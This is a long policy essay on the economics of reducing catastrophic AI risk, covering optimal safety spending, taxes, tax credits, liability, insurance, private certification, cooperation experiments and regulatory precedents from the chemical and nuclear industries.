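None of these models says how much a whole society should spend. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to work it out for the danger that AI kills everyone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, started from the figure of about $10 million that US agencies use for the value of a life. At that price, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. If s is the share of GDP that society should spend each year, then:

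s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here δ is the risk of extinction, V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. With cautious values of 0.01 for η, 1 per cent for δ and 180 for V, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

In the baseline version of Jones's full model, optimal safety spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. The model uses the same initial risk and value of life as the rough calculation, but spending reduces risk much more effectively. Safety work can remove at most half of the risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of that. At the optimal level of spending, η is about 0.28, compared with 0.01 in the rough calculation.

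| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Safety work can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

Optimal spending is lower when spending is very effective, because a smaller budget is enough, but it also drops abruptly to zero when spending is very ineffective. If a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk, Jones's condition for spending anything fails. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third.

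Actual spending is tiny by comparison, though the available estimate is rough. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (2025), a pseudonymous post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts 1 per cent of US GDP at about $290 billion a year and claims that actual spending falls short by a factor of more than a thousand. If the shortfall is measured against that 1 per cent, actual spending would be less than $290 million a year. The total depends on what counts as safety work, but even ten times that amount would be only a hundredth of the $290 billion.

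The gap is therefore real if money can buy safety at roughly Jones's rate, but nobody has measured that rate. One commenter on the forum post doubted that $100 billion a year would do any good, noting that many people trying to reduce the danger accuse one another of making it worse. Jones draws a comparison with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the pandemic, mainly through lost economic activity. By the same logic, the benefits people give up while AI develops more slowly would count as spending on safety, even if the research budget stayed small.

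### Taxes, standards and tax credits

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips that AI runs on and spend the revenue on safety research. One consideration in choosing between a price, such as this tax, and a limit is Martin Weitzman's 1974 argument about regulators who do not know firms' costs. As Guerreiro and colleagues summarise it, limits are better when the benefit of an extra unit changes faster than its cost, because a small mistake in the price then leads to a large mistake in the quantity.

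Suppose a regulator wants about 10 units of safety work but does not know whether a lab's costs are high or low. It can order exactly 10 units, or charge the lab for every unit it leaves undone:

| | Right amount (high costs / low costs) | Amount under the charge | Amount under the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of another unit falls steeply | 9 / 11 | 5 / 15 | 10 / 10 |
| Cost of another unit rises steeply | 9 / 11 | 8.75 / 11.25 | 10 / 10 |

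(In the first row, the next unit after q is worth 60 − 4q and costs q plus either 5 or 15. In the second, it is worth 60 − q and costs 4q plus either 5 or 15. The charge is the one that would be right at average costs.)

If a small shortfall in care could lead to a catastrophe, the first row applies, and the standard is much safer. For harms that grow steadily with use, such as offensive replies, the second row may fit better, and a charge lets each firm adjust to its own costs. Guerreiro and colleagues' argument for limits is separate from Weitzman's and applies even if the regulator knows every cost, as long as the regulator cannot tell what the developer believes.

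Taxes and standards cost labs money, and US politicians worry about giving China an advantage. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes using the tax code to reward safety instead. It estimates that labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. The plan includes a tax credit for safety research, incentives for consumers to buy secure AI products, and a rule that takes back tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work.

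A credit can solve the problem of the technique that costs 30 and is worth 10 to each of six parties. If the government refunds 70 per cent of the cost, one lab can develop the technique for 9 and gain 10. The Treasury pays 21, and the six parties together gain 60, provided the lab shares the result. A smaller credit may achieve nothing, because at 60 per cent the lab would pay 12 for a benefit of 10.

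Credits reward safety-washing, and the government will also pay for some work the lab would have done anyway. In Tsoy's model, if business customers already do their own safety training, subsidizing the provider only replaces some of that training, while subsidizing the customers makes their products safer. A research credit also does not reduce the reward for being first, so a lab could claim the full credit and still race its competitors.

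## Liability, insurance and private certification in place of regulation

A government that doubts its ability to write good safety rules can leave the details to others. Courts can make labs pay for harm, insurers can inspect the labs whose losses they cover, and private certifiers can audit them. All three still depend on the state, because legislatures and judges decide who is liable, reluctant firms buy insurance only if a law makes them, and a certificate is worth little unless the government attaches a benefit to it.

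### Lawsuits or safety rules

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

Liability is well suited to risks that firms understand better than officials do. A firm that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest way to prevent them, and nobody has to tell it how. Labs know more about their models than governments do. Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that nearly all the relevant expertise is inside the industry. But knowing how a model was built is different from knowing how likely it is to cause a disaster, and labs disagree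 about that likelihood.

Relying on lawsuits also saves the yearly salaries of inspectors, but the saving is small when there are only a handful of labs to inspect, and American litigation is expensive once somebody is hurt. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only about half of the compensation awarded in US tort cases (lawsuits over wrongful injuries other than breaches of contract) reaches the victims. Under the federal scheme for people injured by vaccines, an estimated 85 per cent does.

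Liability is a weaker substitute for regulation because AI developers may escape being sued for the harm their models cause. Someone defrauded by a criminal may never learn which model the criminal used. Hugging Face learned whose models had broken into its systems, but its chief executive chose not to sue. The worst kind of catastrophe would leave nobody alive to bring a case.

Shavell concluded that liability should be the main control on ordinary accidents, while the state should directly restrict activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. A frontier lab creates both kinds of risk. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), he showed that liability and regulation generally work best together, because regulators lack information and because firms take too little care when they may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay.

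### When the firm cannot pay

Suppose a lab worth $400 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million. The lab cannot lose more than it is worth, though, so its expected liability is only $40 million. If a precaution costing $100 million removed the danger entirely, society would gain five times what it spent, but the lab would turn it down. The gap opens only when the harm exceeds the lab's value:

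| Harm, at odds of 1 in 10,000 | Expected harm | Lab's expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 million | $10 million |
| $400 billion | $40 million | $40 million |
| $5 trillion | $500 million | $40 million |
| $50 trillion | $5 billion | $40 million |

The usual remedy for a judgment-proof firm is compulsory insurance, since the insurer will charge for losses the firm could not pay itself. But Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. Adding that to the lab's own $400 billion would raise the expected payment by $2 million, and victims would still bear $458 million of the expected harm.

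Trout nevertheless finds that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. He asked whether AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while several start-ups might not. This is a sensible test of what insurance could add, but it does not show that any of these companies could pay for a $5 trillion disaster.

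### Damages for a disaster that has not happened

Ball describes tort liability as America's default way of governing frontier AI. It is mostly state law, and courts will have to work out case by case what it requires of developers. Hadfield and Freedman write in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that plaintiffs are already suing over chatbots they say contributed to self-harm.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, sees two gaps in tort law. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he wrote that victims generally have to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, and that courts can seldom award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. He would close the first gap with strict liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American law already applies strict liability to abnormally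 dangerous activities, and Weil's essay *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes a remedy for the second gap, the judgment-proof problem. Because nobody could collect damages for a catastrophe, he would have courts charge the lab for that risk earlier, when it is sued over a smaller accident. In the example, $460 million of the expected harm is more than the lab could pay. Suppose the same carelessness also carries a 1 in 10 chance of a minor accident. If the court then adds $4.6 billion in punitive damages to the ordinary damages, the lab's expected punitive payment is $460 million, and the $100 million precaution becomes worth buying.

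This works only if minor accidents are much more likely than catastrophes. If the chance of a minor accident were 1 in 1,000, the punitive award would have to be $460 billion, more than the lab is worth. The lab might also prevent minor accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk, which would remove the warnings along with the lawsuits. Weil acknowledges this danger. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the minor accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely, and he wants the formula to give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are connected.

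A court would have to quantify that connection and estimate the probability of an event that has never occurred. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the proper award would differ roughly tenfold. Shavell's *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (2011) points out that ordinary liability has an advantage over taxes because the state does not have to make such estimates. Weil's damages lack that advantage. They also do little to restrain a developer that sincerely thinks the danger is negligible, the type for which liability failed in Guerreiro and colleagues' model.

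In a 2024 article, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung described tort law as mostly a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the core problem of frontier AI. He says most critics doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that any legislature would pass his proposals. By February 2026, his plan also included compulsory insurance that would increase with the dangerous capabilities of a lab's models, according to Harvard College's notice of a talk by Weil.

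### What insurers would and would not do

Insurance can make a firm less careful because someone else pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout concludes that insurers' efforts to prevent losses can outweigh moral hazard only where firms were already taking too little care. He thinks frontier labs take too little care, partly because rivals can copy their safety research and customers pay little to prevent very rare disasters. One lab's accident could also ruin the whole industry's reputation, much as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 damaged nuclear power. Start-up founders also tend to be optimists, and the lab that builds fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

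A single insurer covering every lab would have no stake in which one won the race. It would benefit from a safety technique whichever lab used it, and it would employ people to think about rare losses. It could inspect the labs, refuse to cover some of them, or require particular precautions, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash.

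Trout expects much less from insurance against most other harms:

| Kind of harm | Likely effect of insurance on safety | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders | Large, if cover is compulsory | One big policy justifies inspections and research |
| Faulty products | Small | Customers already press for reliability |
| Small, frequent harms | Small, or even negative | Small policies get little individual attention |
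| Crimes committed with AI | Limited | Insurers struggle when losses depend on what criminals do |
| Harms that surface decades later or have no clear culprit | Small | Courts may never connect them to the insured firm |

A liability insurer can also save money by helping its customer win in court rather than by preventing the accident. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff finding that cyber insurers hired lawyers who buried damaging information about security failures. He therefore thinks insurance works best alongside strict liability, which leaves less to argue about.

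Available insurance is weakest for catastrophes, where Trout thinks it would do the most good. In late 2025, few policies mentioned AI. Brokers expected existing wording to cover most of the failures seen so far, such as invented facts and copyright violations. But more insurers were adding AI exclusions, and Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording, was preparing exclusions for generative AI. Specialist firms such as Armilla and established ones such as Munich Re had begun to sell cover for small and medium-sized product failures. For larger disasters, Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

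He therefore favours a law requiring the few frontier developers to carry perhaps $2 billion or more of insurance for named catastrophes. Insurers could not exclude those catastrophes, and a lab could not satisfy the law by insuring itself through a subsidiary. He thinks a broader requirement with a limit of about $100 million and the usual exclusions would achieve almost nothing.

Insurers would probably refuse to write such large policies. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects some to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, and few or none to go much beyond $500 million. He wants the government to encourage the labs to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and to threaten to make the insurance industry provide joint cover if the labs do not.

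At a rate of 10 per cent, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year. If the odds of a claim were 1 in 10,000, the expected payout would be only $200,000, so almost all of the premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty about the risk. The premium would make labs more careful only if careful labs paid less, and Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers could identify them. Trout replies that insurers can still require precautions as a condition of cover, and that premiums based crudely on the size of a lab's operations would at least discourage it from deploying too much too soon.

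### The nuclear precedent

At first, no insurer would cover nuclear power plants either. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped what operators could owe after an accident, required them to arrange cover, and promised government money for losses above what private insurers would pay. Congress later phased out most of that promise and made the industry insure itself. Under the 1975 amendments, every operator in the country must contribute if an accident exhausts the plant's own policy. Claims go to the operator even when a supplier was at fault, so insurers can concentrate on one party. American Nuclear Insurers, which sells the first layer of cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its premiums to what it finds.

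If six labs under such a scheme each held a $2 billion policy and had to contribute up to $3 billion after an accident at any of them, the victims of a $10 billion accident would be paid in full. The careless lab's insurer would pay $2 billion, and the six labs would split the other $8 billion, at about $1.3 billion each. Every lab would then have a reason to watch the others. But the careless lab would pay only a sixth of the shared $8 billion, and the nuclear operators did not set up effective self-policing until after Three Mile Island, when they also began paying into a mutual in advance.

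The cap is harder to justify for AI. The pool in this example holds $20 billion, or 0.4 per cent of a $5 trillion loss. If the law also capped liability at that sum, a lab worth $400 billion would owe at most $5 billion, counting its insurance, and its expected liability would fall from $40 million to $500,000. Trout argues that a high enough cap does little harm because, beyond some point, larger damages probably don't make a firm take more care. A cap helped create a nuclear industry that investors would not otherwise have financed, but frontier labs have raised enormous sums without one.

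### Certificates in exchange for legal protection

Ball, a former fellow at the Mercatus Center and at Fathom, which promotes independent checks on AI, wants to replace some liability with private oversight. He points out that victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. He argues that a lab is more exposed to lawsuits because courts ask whether a harm was foreseeable, and people can misuse something as general as intelligence in almost any way. In his view, judges and juries with no expertise would end up writing the first safety standards. The telephone comparison is imperfect because a lab can train its model to refuse a fraudster's request, and a phone company cannot do the same with a call.

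Under Ball's plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Participation is voluntary. Developers that pass the audit are protected from tort lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection does not cover accidents the lab itself causes, so OpenAI could still have been sued over the Hugging Face breach. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as one that excludes incidents causing more than $500 million in damage.

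The plan borrows from the "regulatory markets" that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in 2023. They would have the government license competing private regulators and require each company to choose one. In the version that Hadfield describes with Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, elected governments decide which outcomes matter, such as preventing biological attacks or protecting children, and licensed verifiers design and run the tests. Under a bill in Ohio, a developer that submitted to verification would be presumed to have taken reasonable care, and a plaintiff would have to prove otherwise. (Other pending bills also provide for licensed evaluators.)

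A voluntary scheme attracts only labs that fear being sued. If the $5 trillion danger in the earlier example came entirely from misuse, legal protection against it would be worth $40 million to the lab. The lab would refuse any certifier whose demands cost more than that, unless it also wanted protection from smaller claims. The judgment-proof problem therefore weakens Ball's plan as well as liability. Compulsory membership avoids this problem, but it is much closer to ordinary regulation.

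### Would certifiers compete to be lenient?

Labs that choose and pay their own certifiers have a reason to prefer lenient ones. Ball's safeguard is that all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if the commission revokes its licence for negligently overlooking one company's failings. A careful lab should therefore avoid a certifier known to be lax.

The threat of revocation will deter labs from choosing lenient certifiers only if revocation is likely enough. Suppose a strict certifier costs a lab $50 million a year more than a lenient one, and losing its liability protection would cost the lab $1 billion. The lab will choose the strict certifier only if leniency adds more than 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of revocation. That is plausible for frauds that come to light every month. But if the commission acts only after a disaster with odds of 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected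 loss is $100,000 a year, and the lab will choose the lenient certifier. The commission would therefore have to discover lax work before anyone was hurt. It would need its own technical staff to do that, and the shortage of such people in government was a main reason for using private certifiers. The commission might also hesitate to punish a certifier used by most of the leading labs, because the whole industry would lose its protection.

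Compulsory regulatory markets stop labs from opting out, but labs can still look for a lenient verifier. Hadfield and Freedman would let the government withdraw a verifier's licence if it misled the government, lost its independence or fell behind the technology. Judging verifiers by results is practical for common harms, but with a rare catastrophe, careless and rigorous verifiers will have equally clean records until it happens.

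An insurer has more reason to be strict, since it pays when it misjudges a lab. But Trout warns that insurers competing for a new market may charge too little and inspect too little. He would prefer one well-capitalised insurer to several rivals for catastrophic risks, whereas Ball relies on competition to keep oversight cheap and inventive.

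## Laboratory experiments on cooperation

Economists have tested many of these ideas by having people play the games for real money. An experimenter can change one rule, hold everything else fixed and see whether behaviour changes, which is rarely possible with real industries. But the players are mostly students or online volunteers, with perhaps $30 at stake. They have no investors, lawyers or trade secrets, so the experiments are better at showing which institutions help than at predicting what a frontier lab would do.

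### The standard public goods game

In the usual version of the public goods game, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But a selfish player contributes nothing, because a token kept is worth more than the 0.4 it would return. If the other three contribute everything, that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

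Real players are more generous at first. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 earlier experiments in which people began by contributing 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens on average. By the last round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing, and many of the rest gave very little.

Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, attribute the decline to people being willing to contribute if others do, but slightly less than the others. Suppose everyone starts by giving 10 tokens and then gives a tenth less than the group's average in the previous round. By the tenth round they give only 3.9, though nobody has become more selfish. If AI labs each aimed to nearly match their rivals' safety work, that work could shrink in the same way.

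### Letting players punish one another

Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play ten rounds of this game with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players paid one token to cut someone's earnings by 10 per cent and 30 tokens to cut them to zero. Some groups stayed together throughout, while others got new members each round.

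| Average contribution, out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Many players paid to punish strangers, which a selfish player would never do, and they punished the people who gave least most heavily. Anger probably explains much of this. When Fehr and Gächter asked 33 other people how angry they would be at a free rider in a generous group, the average answer was 5.7 out of 7. Punishment also worked quickly. In the groups that stayed together, 89 per cent of players punished for holding back gave more in the next round.

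In the first round, though, groups earned about 40 per cent less with punishment than without it. Groups that stayed together were better off with punishment by the fourth round, but reshuffled groups took until the ninth.

These results support the view that people can enforce cooperation without a government, as Ostrom's villagers did. However, the players knew exactly how much everyone had contributed, whereas an AI lab cannot easily see how carefully its rivals test their models. An AI lab also has no simple way to fine a rival.

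### Choosing a group with sanctions

People may at first avoid a group that can punish them, and later join it. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people, in seven groups of 12, choose at the start of each of 30 rounds whether to play with or without sanctions. Those who chose sanctions could pay one token to take three from another player or to give another player one. In the first round, 37 per cent chose sanctions, and they earned less than the others. By the last round, 93 per cent did. They contributed an average of 19.3 tokens out of 20, against 3.2 among the few who played without sanctions, and they earned more, 51.4 against 41.9.

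Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The result met all their criteria for a successful replication in five of the cities. In Oxford only 64 per cent chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the advantage in earnings was too small to be statistically clear.

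Firms might likewise come to prefer a rule they had first resisted. But the experiment leaves out an important reason to stay outside an agreement, which is the chance to benefit from it without joining. Each project paid only the people who had chosen the same rules, so players who avoided sanctions got nothing from the other group's contributions. A lab that refuses to join a safety agreement, like the absentee in Dixit and Olson's model, still benefits if the agreement makes a catastrophe less likely.

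### When players punish the cooperative

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the game with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the player being punished. Groups of four stayed together for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The table shows average contributions in six of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
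|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Punishment made no statistically significant difference in five of the 16 cities. Players everywhere punished free riders, but in some cities they also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more. Revenge was a likely motive, since players who had just been punished were more inclined to do this. The more common such punishment was in a city, the less people contributed there.

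Students punished cooperators more harshly in countries with a weak rule of law and in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging. A comparison of 16 groups cannot show that better courts would have changed the students' behaviour. But Herrmann and colleagues conclude that private sanctions probably work best alongside effective law enforcement and should not be expected to replace it. In another experiment, Fehr found that punishment of cooperators almost disappeared when judges decided on the sanctions.

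This is some evidence for giving a neutral authority the power to punish. If labs had to police each other, a lab accused of carelessness could retaliate with an accusation of its own, and outsiders would struggle to tell which lab was honest.

### Avoiding a shared disaster

In all these games players cooperate to gain something, whereas AI safety is largely about avoiding a loss. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 each, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing it all, depending on the treatment.

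| Chance of losing everything if the group misses the target | Expected money left if nobody pays | Money left if all pay an equal share | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 per cent, players did better on average by keeping their money, so it was reasonable to miss the target. At 90 per cent, every group had a strong common interest in paying, but half narrowly missed the target. A higher risk made cooperation more likely but did not guarantee it, even among six people who all knew the odds and the target.

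### What happens when nobody knows the threshold

The members of a group may not know how much effort is enough. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. When players knew the threshold for disaster, the fear of crossing it made them almost certain to cooperate. They still cooperated when they were unsure how bad the disaster would be, but cooperation collapsed when they were unsure where the threshold lay.

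Suppose each of six players can pay up to €10 into a fund, and each loses €15 if the fund falls short of €30. If the other five have paid €5 each, the sixth can avoid the loss by paying €5 too. This is an assurance game. It remains one if the loss could be anything from €5 to €25, because paying €5 still prevents an average loss of €15.

Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between €10 and €50. The average is still €30, but an extra euro reduces the chance of disaster by at most 2.5 percentage points. That is worth €0.375 to the player who pays it and €2.25 to all six together. The uncertainty therefore turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by paying nothing, whatever the others do. All six then lose €15, although they could have ruled out the disaster by paying about €8.33 each.

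Nobody knows how capable an AI model can become before it is too dangerous. If labs knew the exact point, each would have a strong reason to stop before it, and might need only to check that the others had stopped too. When the point could be almost anywhere, one more step adds a little risk but brings a definite commercial advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sometimes slow down together without a government, but they know exactly when their technology has overtaken safety. Real labs don't know this, so they would probably find it harder to slow down together.

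Better research could help by narrowing the range. In the example, cooperation becomes stable again once the range is less than €15 wide. A government could also set a legal limit within the range. Officials would not know the true danger point either, but every lab would know where the penalty began. The limit might be much too strict or too lax, and the experiment does not show where to set it.

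### Weakest links and group size

Barrett and Dannenberg's game adds everyone's efforts together, but a single careless lab might cause a catastrophe however careful the others are. In 1990, John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil tested a pure weakest-link game, in which each player chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned an amount that depended on that choice and the lowest choice in the group. Each player earned $1.30 a round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

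In groups of 14 to 16, the lowest choice soon fell to 1 and stayed there, even though everyone would have earned nearly twice as much at 7. Most pairs who played together repeatedly settled on 7 under the same incentives, but trust was much harder in the large groups. As in the earlier assurance game with six labs, the more players there are, the more confident each must be in every other player. If the others choose either 1 or 7, choosing 7 makes sense only if a player is more than 50 per cent confident that a single partner will choose 7, or more than 95 per cent confident that each of 15 others will.

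The number of frontier labs is closer to the size of the pairs than to that of the large groups. The labs can also talk to one another, which these players could not. Both facts make agreement more plausible, as long as no lab gains by being less careful than the others. No player in this game gained that way, so the game cannot show what labs would do in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Experiments framed as an AI race

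Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play companies racing for technological supremacy, and 340 finished the experiment. In each round, each member of a pair chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won 100 units, worth £2, but could lose all earnings from the race in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The table gives the expected earnings of players who always make the same choice, and how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

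| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Actual Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, two players who always chose Unsafe did slightly better than two who always chose Safe, so there was no dilemma. At 60 and 90 per cent, the choice between always Safe and always Unsafe was an assurance game. Many people still chose Unsafe at 90 per cent, although two players who always chose Safe would have earned almost nine times as much as two who always chose Unsafe.

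Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no clear difference, and neither did a player's general taste for gambling. Their main findings came from later exploration of the data. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so, which fits an assurance game. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker, because being behind was linked to more Unsafe choices mainly when both players had just chosen Safe, and that link was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

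This is a reasonably sound experiment on how people respond to a rival, but it provides little evidence about regulation. Every player had a competitor, so there is no comparison with development outside a race. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, not the rival or outsiders. The experiment also did not test audits, liability or a common rule, which Fernández Domingos and Han leave to future work.

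Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same race. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. It is unclear how well the models understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the expected payoff only 17 per cent. Its share of Unsafe choices varied from zero to about a third, depending on the story used to present the same rules. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

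*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that models from different providers behave similarly in competitive games but differently in cooperative ones. This difference matters for companies that want AI agents to negotiate for them. It also makes a language model a poor stand-in for the head of an AI lab in a cooperation experiment, because the result would depend heavily on which model the researchers chose.

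## The record of regulation and self-regulation in other industries

Researchers judge an industry rule by looking for a comparison, such as firms that stayed out of a scheme or a country that kept the old law.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the reputation of the whole chemical industry suffered. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the US public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies, so a firm could do little on its own to restore its reputation.

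In 1989, the chemical industry's US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of six codes containing more than 100 management practices, and required every member to adopt it. The codes required firms to reduce pollution but did not specify by how much. Firms graded their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

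King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using federal records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants. They gave more weight to more dangerous chemicals and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members started out dirtier than similar firms, and King and Lenox found no sign that they improved faster. In some versions of the analysis members improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for permanent differences between firms. The programme therefore doesn't seem to have helped, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it did harm. Meanwhile, the whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that non-members were matching.

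Dirty firms may have joined to avoid blame. If outsiders cannot check what members do, they cannot tell a careless member from a careful one, and after an accident the careless member can say that it followed the industry's code. Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the industry as a whole.

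More charitably, members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier, and the programme may have prevented spills or injuries that the data do not cover. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry's representative replied that the programme had changed, with a new management system replacing the old codes and a compulsory security programme now including third-party checks.

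### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

America's nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations on the advice of a panel that President Carter appointed after the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, these visits are intrusive, and the institute briefs each company's chief executive on the results.

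James Ellis, a former head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, listed numerical grades, confidentiality, pressure from other companies and insurance rates among the reasons the institute works. Plants can be frank with its inspectors because the findings aren't published, but a poor grade still has consequences. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, says a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Operators also help pay for one another's accidents under the Price-Anderson Act.

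The institute also has a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. King and Lenox report that the institute twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a review by Congress's auditors, noted that the institute had no legal authority over the operators, and that the NRC did not routinely use the institute's reports in place of its own inspections.

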